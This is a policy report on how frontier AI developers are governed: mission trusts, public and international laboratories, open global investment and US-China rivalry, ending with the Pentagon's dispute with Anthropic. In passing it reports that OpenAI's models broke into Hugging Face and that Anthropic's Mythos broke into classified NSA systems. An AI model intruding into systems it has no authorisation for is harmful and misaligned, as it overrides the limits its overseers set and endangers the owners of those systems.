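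The trustees cannot order a delay themselves. They can replace a director who votes the wrong way, but they would have to learn of the dispute, agree on what to do and find a successor within the week. According to loops, Anthropic must notify them before taking certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Customers who use a model on Anthropic's servers do not receive a copy of it, so an ordinary launch may not count as a transfer. In that case, the trustees would depend on a director or an employee to warn them.

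One possible route is the board's safety and risk committee. Its two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the trust chose both, so they don't need to please the founders to keep their seats. They also have other careers and would probably rely on Anthropic's staff to explain why a reassuring score might be wrong.

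Other groups have even less direct control. The founders' 50.1% applies to shareholder votes, and shareholders don't vote on model releases. Public investors could sue after a release. Employees could refuse to work on the launch or threaten to leave. At OpenAI, employees' threats to leave proved more effective than the board's legal powers.

Anthropic's structure protects a cautious chief executive from investors much better than it protects the public from a hasty one. If the chief executive wanted to wait and investors wanted the revenue, they could sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founders or sell control to a more aggressive buyer. The directors could defend the delay as part of their legal duty. Anthropic had also warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, as NDTV Profit reports.

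### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a theory of why companies that start with social aims tend to lose them. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they call this tendency amoral drift. They assume shareholders care about the harm a company does, but only to the extent that they feel responsible for it.

A company's shares might be worth $100 if it operates cleanly and $120 if it pollutes, with pollution doing $30 of damage per share. If a bidder who planned to pollute offered $110, shareholders who decided together and counted the damage would refuse. But someone who owned 1,000 of a billion shares would gain $10,000 by selling, and her refusal would almost certainly not stop the takeover, so she would sell, and so would the others. Directors who wanted to keep control would anticipate this and start polluting before a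 bidder appeared. Hart and Zingales add that directors often believe they have a duty to maximise the share price, so a company can start polluting without any bidder.

This mechanism requires many small shareholders and a company that a bidder can buy. Anthropic now has many small shareholders, but none of them can sell control of the company. Hart and Zingales suggest protective charter terms, shares with unequal votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations, and Anthropic has a version of each. Drift through a takeover is unlikely as long as the founders' share and the trust remain in place.

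People other than shareholders can still put commercial pressure on Anthropic. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies have guarded against shareholders but neglected "superstakeholders", meaning employees, suppliers and others who have a large stake in future profits and are hard to replace. Microsoft and OpenAI's staff had this power over OpenAI in 2023, and Anthropic's researchers and cloud suppliers may have it over Anthropic.

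The theory is weaker if these people care about more than money. Researchers who can easily find another job can also threaten to leave over a reckless launch. Anthropic's Class E stock gives employees some votes that do not grow with their wealth. Much depends on whom a company hires, and one growing as fast as Anthropic may attract more people who come mainly for the pay.

### Ben & Jerry's and the risk of guardians

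Hart and Zingales worry that a social mission will be too weak, while Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry about what happens when its guardians are strong. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) describes Fried and Reiter's paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, and interviews Fried.

When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold pension fund investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and in territories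 under Israeli control, which the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated from its ice cream business altogether.

Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians who can overrule investors may hurt those investors and defeat their own mission. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and he kept his job. Fried thinks some of the researchers most worried about safety then left, and that safety probably suffered.

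The harm that the dispute over Israel did to Unilever's investors is hard to measure, because the dispute accounts for only part of their loss. Gioino reports that the shares fell 8% in the first week and that the company's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also lowered its profit margin forecast in that first week because of rising costs, and its shares fell again in January 2022 when investors disliked its attempt to buy a large consumer health business.

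The backfiring is better documented, but it happened because Unilever could work around Ben & Jerry's independent board. Unilever owned the company and could sell the Israeli rights to the brand. Anthropic has no parent company, and the trust chooses most of the board that would have to approve a similar sale. Unilever's shareholders also had little to gain from the independent board's decision, whereas a delay that prevents an AI disaster might save Anthropic's shareholders from ruin.

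Fried prefers Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because investors could abolish the trust. He calls this power a kill switch and expects it to keep the trustees moderate, since they "don't want to be thrown out". Someone who wants development insulated from profit would consider the kill switch a flaw. The trustees would be weakest when safety was most expensive, because investors would then have the strongest reason to abolish the trust.

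Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic published the terms of its listing. If founders and employees now hold the power to overrule the trust, that power no longer restrains the trustees on behalf of public investors, because trustees who fear removal would pay more attention to the founders than to those investors. Fried's reason for preferring Anthropic would then be weaker.

All of this evidence comes from three companies. At two of them, the guardians lost a public fight with people who had more practical power, and Anthropic's trust has not yet been publicly tested in such a fight. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both held senior posts at OpenAI during its crisis, later founded AI companies without mission guardians.

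### Whether a careful company can displace careless ones

Suppose a mission trust worked perfectly. The company it controlled would still have rivals. Joshua Gans, an economist and not the Gan whose race model appears earlier, asks what such a company could do about them in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*

Gans assumes that the dangers of artificial general intelligence are real, that safe products are possible, and that some funders will pay for them even at the expense of profit. These assumptions favour the company, but he concludes that it still cannot minimise the harm from unrestricted products that for-profit firms release.

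For example, some customers might value an unrestricted AI service at $100 a month and a safe one at $80, because the safe one refuses some of their requests. Each service costs $20 a month per customer to run. The for-profit firm selling the unrestricted service has already paid for its research, so it would rather cut its price to $20 than lose the customer. At that price the customer comes out $80 ahead, which the safe service can match only by being free. The careful company would then lose $20 a month on each customer. With 100 million customers, it would lose $24 billion a year for as long as its rival was willing to sell at $20.

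Before it builds anything, the for-profit firm expects the funders to give up such a costly price war, so their good intentions do not discourage it from developing the unrestricted product.

Gans's result depends on customers preferring the unrestricted service and on its harm falling mostly on others. Businesses that suffer from a model's mistakes prefer the more careful service, so a careful company can win their business at a profit. The result applies best to uses where safety means refusing requests, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Even a few customers with such requests could do a great deal of damage.

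A careful company could also influence its rivals without taking their customers. It could publish safety research, share tests or support a law that would stop every company from selling the unrestricted product. These are the strongest replies to Gans, but they all depend on other developers or on governments.

Anthropic's plans are consistent with this limit. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow its capabilities alone to let safety work keep up, because it wants the whole industry to slow down together. The filing also treats AI that helps build better AI as central to the business, and says that falling behind on it could mean losing to rivals. A mission trust has little effect on that reasoning, since trustees who share it would approve the same plan.

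### Whether different legal forms lead to different behaviour

The clearest test of these structures would be to compare companies that have them with companies that don't. Lévesque attempts this in the November 2026 report cited earlier, which she wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. She compares Google, whose parent Alphabet is a conventional corporation, with OpenAI, which has changed its corporate structure twice, and with Anthropic. She finds that their missions sound alike and that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" because each needs enormous sums to train and run its models.

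OpenAI's history supports her explanation. The need for money led it to add a for-profit arm and later to remove the cap on investors' returns, and its legal structure did little to limit this market pressure. Similarly, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development while its trust was in place.

Lévesque goes further and writes that the companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". A single clear exception would disprove that, and there are at least two candidates. Anthropic kept limits on military use of its models, although this led to a damaging dispute with the US government, and OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face. Both decisions may have served the companies' long-term interests by protecting their reputations or keeping their staff. But if any caution that might benefit a company later counts as financial interest, no decision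 could ever disprove the claim. Lévesque is more careful elsewhere in the same introduction, where she says it is unclear whether the companies have the right incentives.

The comparison also covers only three companies, and the contrast between them is small. They sell similar products to similar customers and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they would tend to behave alike whatever their legal form. Alphabet is less conventional than it looks, because its two founders hold a majority of the votes, much as Anthropic's do. A mission trust might change only a few decisions in a decade. If the trustees have never had to oppose management, years of ordinary market behaviour would be little evidence of what they would do in an emergency.

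The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that legal form has made little visible difference to how these companies raise money and compete. It does not show whether a trust would stop a release that its directors believed was dangerous.

If competition limits what one company's structure can achieve, a rule for every company might achieve more. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose changing corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. Anthropic already has such a committee but could abolish it. A legal requirement would also bind its rivals and would remain in force after a change of leadership. But the committee's members would still depend on whoever elects the board, so the law would also need to specify who appoints them, what information they receive and whether they can stop a release.

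## Public and international laboratories as an alternative to companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to put a mission above profit, and both took investors' money to pay for chips. Governments could pay for the chips instead. A publicly funded laboratory would have no shareholders, so it could hold back a doubtful model for a month without worrying about its next funding round.

Supporters of an international AI laboratory usually call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded near Geneva in 1954 to build machines that no single country could afford. CERN's member states fund it directly and govern it through a council. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, each state has one vote and sends two delegates, one representing its government and the other its scientists. A treaty also gives CERN the legal immunities of an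 international organisation, and Chatham House thinks these make it better protected from political pressure than any national laboratory.

### Four plans with one name

People mean very different things by a public or international AI laboratory. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts and finds no consistent view of what the institution would be for. Most proposals are for a public counterweight to the companies, a shared safety institute, a European industrial project or a single joint developer. Only the joint developer would remove frontier AI from investors' control.

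A public laboratory would build and share its own AI as a counterweight to companies, which would continue operating as before. The physicist Giorgio Parisi has proposed one for Europe, and Italy's Democratic Party supports the proposal. Il Riformista's *CERN per l’IA, Bonaldi* reports the party's working estimate that it would initially cost €700 million to €1 billion a year.

Seven European countries launched a similar project, the European Future AI Initiative, on December 2, 2026. It will be a nonprofit laboratory owned by a consortium of states, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The states are considering adding 100 million hours of chip time a year, enough to run about 11,400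 chips continuously. By comparison, Elon Musk's xAI was using a cluster of 100,000 chips in 2024. The laboratory plans to work on simulation, models of the physical world and tools for science. It has not yet set the terms on which others may reuse its results.

A public counterweight to the companies gives researchers and public services an alternative, but it does little to change how the companies behave. If it competed for their customers, it would face the price war described in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, at taxpayers' expense. If it raced them to new capabilities, it would add another competitor, which increases the danger in Gan's model.

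Chatham House mainly considers a shared safety institute, which would test the companies' models rather than build competing ones. It could also publish the tests and auditing tools that companies have little reason to supply. It would need its own computing centre, steady funding, and privileged access to the companies' models and training data. Access would be the hardest of these to secure. Companies have voluntarily promised some, but Chatham House is unsure what those promises are worth without a legal duty to keep them. Some tests may require a copy of the model, which the company would be afraid of losing. The institute's staff would also work apart from the people building the models, so they might learn of problems late.

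Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used the phrase "CERN for AI" for industrial policy in 2025, applying it to "gigafactories", which are very large data centres. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* warned that Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might be left out. Governments would provide up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion, according to Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro*. The private partners must pay all the running costs and show that they can support themselves by selling services, so the plan does not insulate AI development from profit.

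### A design for a European frontier laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants Europe to have a public laboratory that trains frontier models. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, which the think tank compares to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the laboratory's whole three-year budget would pay for roughly one year of Anthropic's computing. The estimate dates from 2024, and building frontier models has become much more expensive since.

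*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the laboratory would be run. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside researchers, while in-house teams would do the work that needed tight security. A board of member states would have final control. Two independent expert boards would advise it publicly, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and deploying models. The first members would be EU states, neighbouring states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at lower tiers, with less access to sensitive technology. Juijn and colleagues want the laboratory to publish what it safely can, keep the rest secret, and share the benefits among participating governments and businesses.

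This plan would still use private money. Besides public contributions, the laboratory would take funds from selected companies, charge licence fees and rent out its computers. The companies would not have final control, but they could still have a great deal of influence, as Microsoft did at OpenAI without a vote on its nonprofit board. If the laboratory depended largely on licence fees, it would also have a reason to please its customers.

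Political pressure could replace some of the commercial pressure. If the laboratory had a model with a doubtful safety score, the expert boards could object to its release, but the member states would decide. A government that had promised its voters a European champion might push for release as hard as a company's shareholders would.

### One laboratory for everyone

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies agreed to one, and he replied, "I think so." He described an international project like CERN, in which the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together, and philosophers, economists and social scientists would help work out what people want from it. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist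 Robert Wright. Wright thought Hassabis's answer was easy to give because nobody expects the other companies to agree.

Hassabis said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" without some minimum standards worldwide. In April he told an audience that international cooperation was "very hard with geopolitics as it is today", Fortune (2026) reported.

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, tried to work out how companies and countries could get from here to a joint laboratory. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, would have them work in this order:

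1. Build chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable state attackers.
2. Do safety research together, and agree on how much risk to accept at each new level of capability.
3. Pool computing power, engineers and technical secrets to train far more capable models.
4. Distribute the benefits, mostly through remote access and weaker versions of the models.

Security comes first because thieves would otherwise take whatever the laboratory built. Members would agree on how much risk is acceptable before pooling their resources, and Brundage wants the public to have a say in that decision. He asks, for example, whether people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level.

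The main benefit would be a large lead. Brundage argues that a laboratory far ahead of everyone else could take its time over safety, and that a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety completely. Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports the first point. Brundage accepts that projects outside the laboratory would still limit how long it could wait.

Members could commit resources gradually. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its commitment to 3%. Members could also sign contracts that bind them only once enough others have signed. Brundage does not say which results the laboratory would give away and which the companies could sell, though companies would probably want to know that before contributing.

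### Objections to a public laboratory

The most common worry is that a public laboratory would be slow. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers took a decade to design and build CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Chatham House expects an AI laboratory to grow faster, because chips and servers come in standard units. But von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and the first should open in mid-2028. If training costs keep rising 2.4-fold a year, they will have grown nearly twentyfold by then. Brundage accepts that his laboratory could turn into an ineffective bureaucracy. He would let companies do whatever they do better, such as making chips, and plan in advance how to close the laboratory if it failed. Slowness could ruin a laboratory that had to catch up with the companies, but it would do much less harm to one that had absorbed them, since that laboratory would be partly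 meant to slow development.

Public laboratories would find it hard to hire staff. Juijn and colleagues report that only 71% of AI researchers who attend graduate school in Europe go on to work there, and that leading companies offer the best researchers millions of dollars in shares. The Centre for Future Generations suggests hiring a few famous scientists to attract the rest, as the British and American AI safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. OpenAI succeeded early on in hiring at lower salaries, which shows that a mission can attract people, but it soon offered its staff a financial stake as well. Even CERN has turned to a company for help with AI, agreeing in October 2026 to build a physics model with the French developer Mistral, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

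A single laboratory would also concentrate power. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. To address this, Brundage proposes keeping the machines in one place but spreading the decisions widely. The riskiest decisions would need approval from more parties, and randomly chosen citizens could make some of them, so that a country with a secret project of its own could not use its vote to hold the laboratory back.

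Countries would find it hard to agree on how to divide votes in an international AI laboratory. CERN gives every member the same vote, but the United States would be unlikely to accept that arrangement if it supplied most of the chips. Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built a global satellite network, tied votes to each country's investment and use, but also had a second chamber where every country had one vote. A similar compromise might work for AI, though it would give poor countries little say over deployment unless the second chamber had real powers.

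Leaks would be a bigger problem for an international AI laboratory than for CERN, which wants people to copy its discoveries. Bostrom doubts that a laboratory could prevent espionage if its staff came from all over the world and some perhaps had diplomatic protection. Brundage suggests letting each team know only part of the method, so that one leaker could not reveal all of it. He recognises that this could make it harder for outsiders to trust the laboratory. He would keep only the models and key methods secret, not the project itself.

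Some supporters of international control think an inspection agency would do more good than any laboratory. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They argue that the main problem is that nobody can make the companies obey limits, and that a new laboratory would take years of political effort without changing that. This objection is strong against a European laboratory that has to catch up, since the companies would go on as before. It is weaker against a joint developer, which would need inspectors anyway to find secret rivals.

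An agency and a laboratory could also support each other. In a proposal published by the Future of Life Institute (2024), only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large numbers of chips, and a single joint laboratory would do all frontier training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise treats access to advanced chips as countries' main reason to join, though it warns that building such institutions could take decades. Inspectors would need reliable tests for dangerous models. Those tests do not exist yet, and a public laboratory could help develop them.

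### The Human Genome Project and Celera

Public laboratories have already raced a company in another field, human genetics. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with public funding and aimed to read all human DNA by 2005, at a cost of about $3 billion. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, that promised to do it in three years for about a tenth of the money. The public laboratories posted new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera combined those sequences with its own and sold access to the result. Academics could use its data for research without paying but could not pass it on, and anyone who wanted to make a product from it had to negotiate a licence.

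To keep up with its rival, the public project set earlier deadlines and put a rough draft ahead of the finished sequence. Its funders also added money. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public laboratories finished in 2003, two years ahead of their original plan. Although the laboratories had no investors, competition still affected their schedule.

By 2003 the public project had also sequenced the genes that only Celera had sequenced before, so Celera's control over any gene lasted at most two years. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams measured the effect of that control by comparing Celera's genes with genes that had always been public. Because the public laboratories might have sequenced the most promising genes first, she also followed individual genes as they moved out of Celera's control. She estimated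 that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%, and the effect lasted after the restrictions ended.

Her estimate covers only the harm from Celera's restrictions, not the company's overall effect. Competition from Celera probably sped up the public project. In later work with Bhaven Sampat, she found that, on average, patents on human genes had little effect on follow-on research. Celera's particular terms may therefore have done more harm than private ownership itself.

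The genome case supports a public counterweight to companies more than a joint developer, because the public project limited the company's control by giving the same knowledge away. Giving away frontier AI would be riskier, because criminals could also use a published model and nobody could recall it. Sequencing the genome was also a finite task, so public funders had to match one company for only a few years, whereas a public AI laboratory would have to match several much richer companies for as long as AI kept improving.

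### Opening a company's shares to the world

Bostrom, who co-wrote the first race model, proposes "open global investment", which would keep AI development in private companies but open their ownership to the world. One or more listed companies would develop AGI under the host country's safety rules, and foreign citizens, pension funds and governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The company could reserve shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. It would put some data centres abroad to discourage the host government from seizing the company. It could also install switches that let a large enough group of other countries shut down the data centres in the host country.

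A national laboratory owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere, and their governments would have reason to compete with it or sabotage it. The plan addresses this problem through foreign shareholders, who would profit if the company succeeded and so might race less hard. An international laboratory modelled on CERN could also include other countries, but it would need a treaty and a huge public budget, while the plan could use existing stock markets and property law.

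Bostrom also trusts property law more than international agreements. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States agreed to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Under US law, a later statute can override even a ratified treaty. By contrast, the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for compensation.

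He argues that his plan would also be fairer than nationalisation. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, he estimates world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. A US project owned equally by all Americans would score 0.96. But owning shares does not always bring control. Foreigners can now buy Anthropic's shares, while its founders and its trust keep control.

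Open investment might change what a company's owners want, though it would not shield the company from profit. In the release example at the start of this report, launching early was good for the developer but bad for everyone taken together. If everyone in the world owned an equal share of the developer, its shareholders would want it to wait. But actual shareholders are much richer than average, and each small investor has little influence. Hart and Zingales expect companies to drift from their social aims in this situation.

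*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) collects the main criticisms of Bostrom's plan and his replies. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objects that the plan would reward founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, about 1/1,500 of its value at the November listing. Bostrom replies that it may be wrong to punish people retroactively for investing under the existing rules, though governments could tax very large gains more heavily.

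Critics also say the plan does nothing about an AI that escapes control. Bostrom answers that both the company and the host government could stop a dangerous model, whereas a government laboratory would have only one veto. But a second veto helps only if the company and the government have different reasons to hurry. If both fear a foreign rival, they may both approve the launch. His plan also works with either one company or many, and with many, the commercial race continues.

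The promise to foreign investors may be hard to keep. China offers them weaker legal protection, which Bostrom thinks makes the plan less likely there but no less desirable. Foreign investors in an American company could keep their shares and still lose access to its AI. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's model Fable 5 over domestic cybersecurity concerns, with little thought for the allies who depended on it. Bostrom expects that fear of losing access could lead countries such as China to keep building their own AI, even if they owned a large stake in an American company.

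## How rivalry between states affects AI development

Fear of depending on a foreign power's AI also affects how governments treat domestic developers. A government worried about a rival can push a company to work faster or drop its restrictions, even if it owns no shares in the company.

### How the pressure reaches developers

Governments are large customers and can set conditions. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A developer that forbids some lawful use must then either drop the restriction or lose the Pentagon as a customer.

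State involvement can slow AI development, because export controls can restrain domestic companies as well as foreign rivals. Since 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China, which slows Chinese developers but also gives Beijing a reason to fund its own chipmakers. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the export controls that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 barred foreign nationals from using it and forced the company to disable the stronger Mythos as well.

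According to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pressed leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle that the government would choose. Washington also backs Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. A government with a stake in a developer would have a financial reason to want fast growth as well as a strategic one. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng proposes using state subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI.

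A government that wants to help its AI companies compete can loosen regulation, which costs it less than a subsidy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told federal agencies to remove rules that hinder AI development, and to consider a US state's AI laws when deciding whether to give that state AI funding. Officials who believe they are in a race tend to see a safety rule as a handicap unless the rival has the same rule.

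### Racing without shareholders

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams neglect safety because they don't want to lose, even though the model doesn't include profits. A government may care more about losing than a company does.

Suppose five companies race to develop AI, and each minds a rival's victory 0.4 times as much as a disaster. If capability ranges from 0 to 1 and no team knows how capable any team is, each chooses a safety level of 1/(0.4 × 5), or 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Suppose two governments then seize the companies and merge them into two national laboratories. If the laboratories minded losing no more than the companies did, both would choose complete safety. But if each government thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the safety level is 1/(1 × 2), or 0.5, so the chance of disaster is still 50%, even with three fewer competitors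 and no shareholders.

The Manhattan Project had no investors, and many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the US Army tested a bomb about two months after Germany surrendered.

A secret state laboratory would also lack some of the checks on companies, such as published accounts and staff who can leave for a competitor.

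### The case for staying ahead

People who want their country to compete weigh the risks of a race against what might happen if their country dropped out. An authoritarian government that built the most capable AI first could watch its whole population and fight with weapons that need no soldiers, so it would depend much less on people who might refuse its orders. On this view, a somewhat riskier race can be better than a safe victory for such a government.

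This argument assumes that democracies will limit their own use of AI. Amodei, who worries about "AI-enabled totalitarianism", argued in January 2026 that democracies also need firm limits at home. His company's dispute with the Pentagon, described below, was about two such limits.

A lead can also give a country time to work on safety. A country nine months ahead could spend six of them on safety and still finish first, provided its rival did not speed up or steal the work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its lead this way when it can see its rivals' capabilities.

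It is unclear who would give up some of the American lead over China to work on safety. Several companies share the lead, and any one that paused would fall behind the others before it fell behind China. The government could order them all to pause together, but a government that values the lead for its own sake has little reason to do so.

The American lead may also be small. 周 reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic already had stronger models than Opus 4.8 by then, so the result is better evidence of a narrow gap with widely used American models than with the best ones.

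### How each side's fear justifies the other's speed

The main argument against competing is that one country's efforts to stay ahead make its rival try harder. When the American company Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it limited access and offered the model for defensive security work. An article in China-US Focus treats the "Mythos Moment" as a strategic juncture for China to break the West's technological monopolies. Anthropic's caution about releasing the model did not make its existence less alarming in China.

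Chinese observers also doubt that restraint would benefit China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, in an interview republished by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues that the last three US administrations all assumed that China is America's most important competitor in AI. A Chinese official who agrees would expect the US to tighten its controls whatever China did.

Mutual suspicion also makes it hard for either side to propose slowing down. A freeze preserves the leader's advantage, so the follower distrusts the leader's offer. If the follower proposes a freeze, the leader suspects that the follower wants time to catch up.

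The strength of this objection depends on why each country is hurrying. If China would build advanced AI just as fast without American competition, the United States would give up a lead and gain nothing by holding back. If China is largely reacting to the United States, American restraint could slow both countries. China also wants AI for economic growth, so some of its effort would probably continue either way.

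### What the two governments have said

The American AI Action Plan begins by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. But it treats safety as something to pursue alongside speed and does not propose a slower pace.

The US government moved somewhat towards oversight in 2026. According to Persuasion, the head of the National Security Agency said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, and the administration then set up voluntary reviews of models before release. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and his main American rivals backed him, but Trump refused. His reason was that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Alberto in his newsletter The Algorithmic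 Bridge.

China's government did not accept a slowdown either. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, first complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". State newspapers were harsher. China Daily suspected a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The newspapers had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei's plan would start with developers in democracies and bring in China later. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argues that governments should heed the warning without using it to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry.

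A day later Guo was more conciliatory. He called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and said no country or company could solve the problem alone, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). He wanted the United Nations to play the main role. China had also just published the third version of its AI safety framework, which classifies risks and recommends safeguards.

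The strongest Chinese warning came on November 16 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. 青原 also wrote that repeated export controls by "individual countries" have damaged trust and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment.

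jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. Six months earlier, the same journal had published Yu (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, where the head of a Chinese government research academy cited Xi Jinping's instruction that faster AI development is a strategic question for the country. Chinese state media do sometimes give space to the case for going slower. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with the scientist Zeng Yi under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

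The Qiushi essay proposes modest remedies. A shorter version on the journal's website, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for safety limits that nobody may cross and for AI to stay under human control. To build trust, it proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That order makes early agreement easier but delays cooperation on the subject the essay presents as most alarming.

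Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the essay appeared. Trump said afterwards that they would do "some joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's short official record of the meeting adds little detail. Both governments have therefore acknowledged a shared danger without committing to slow AI development.

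### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon provides detailed evidence of what happens when a developer refuses its own government. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could select and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

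Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so surveillance could be lawful and still dangerous. The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. This is a serious point about accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic partly agreed. Amodei said that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

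Hegseth threatened Anthropic rather than just changing suppliers. On February 24, 2026, he gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, these threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential. When the deadline came, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

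The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk in the legal definition | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
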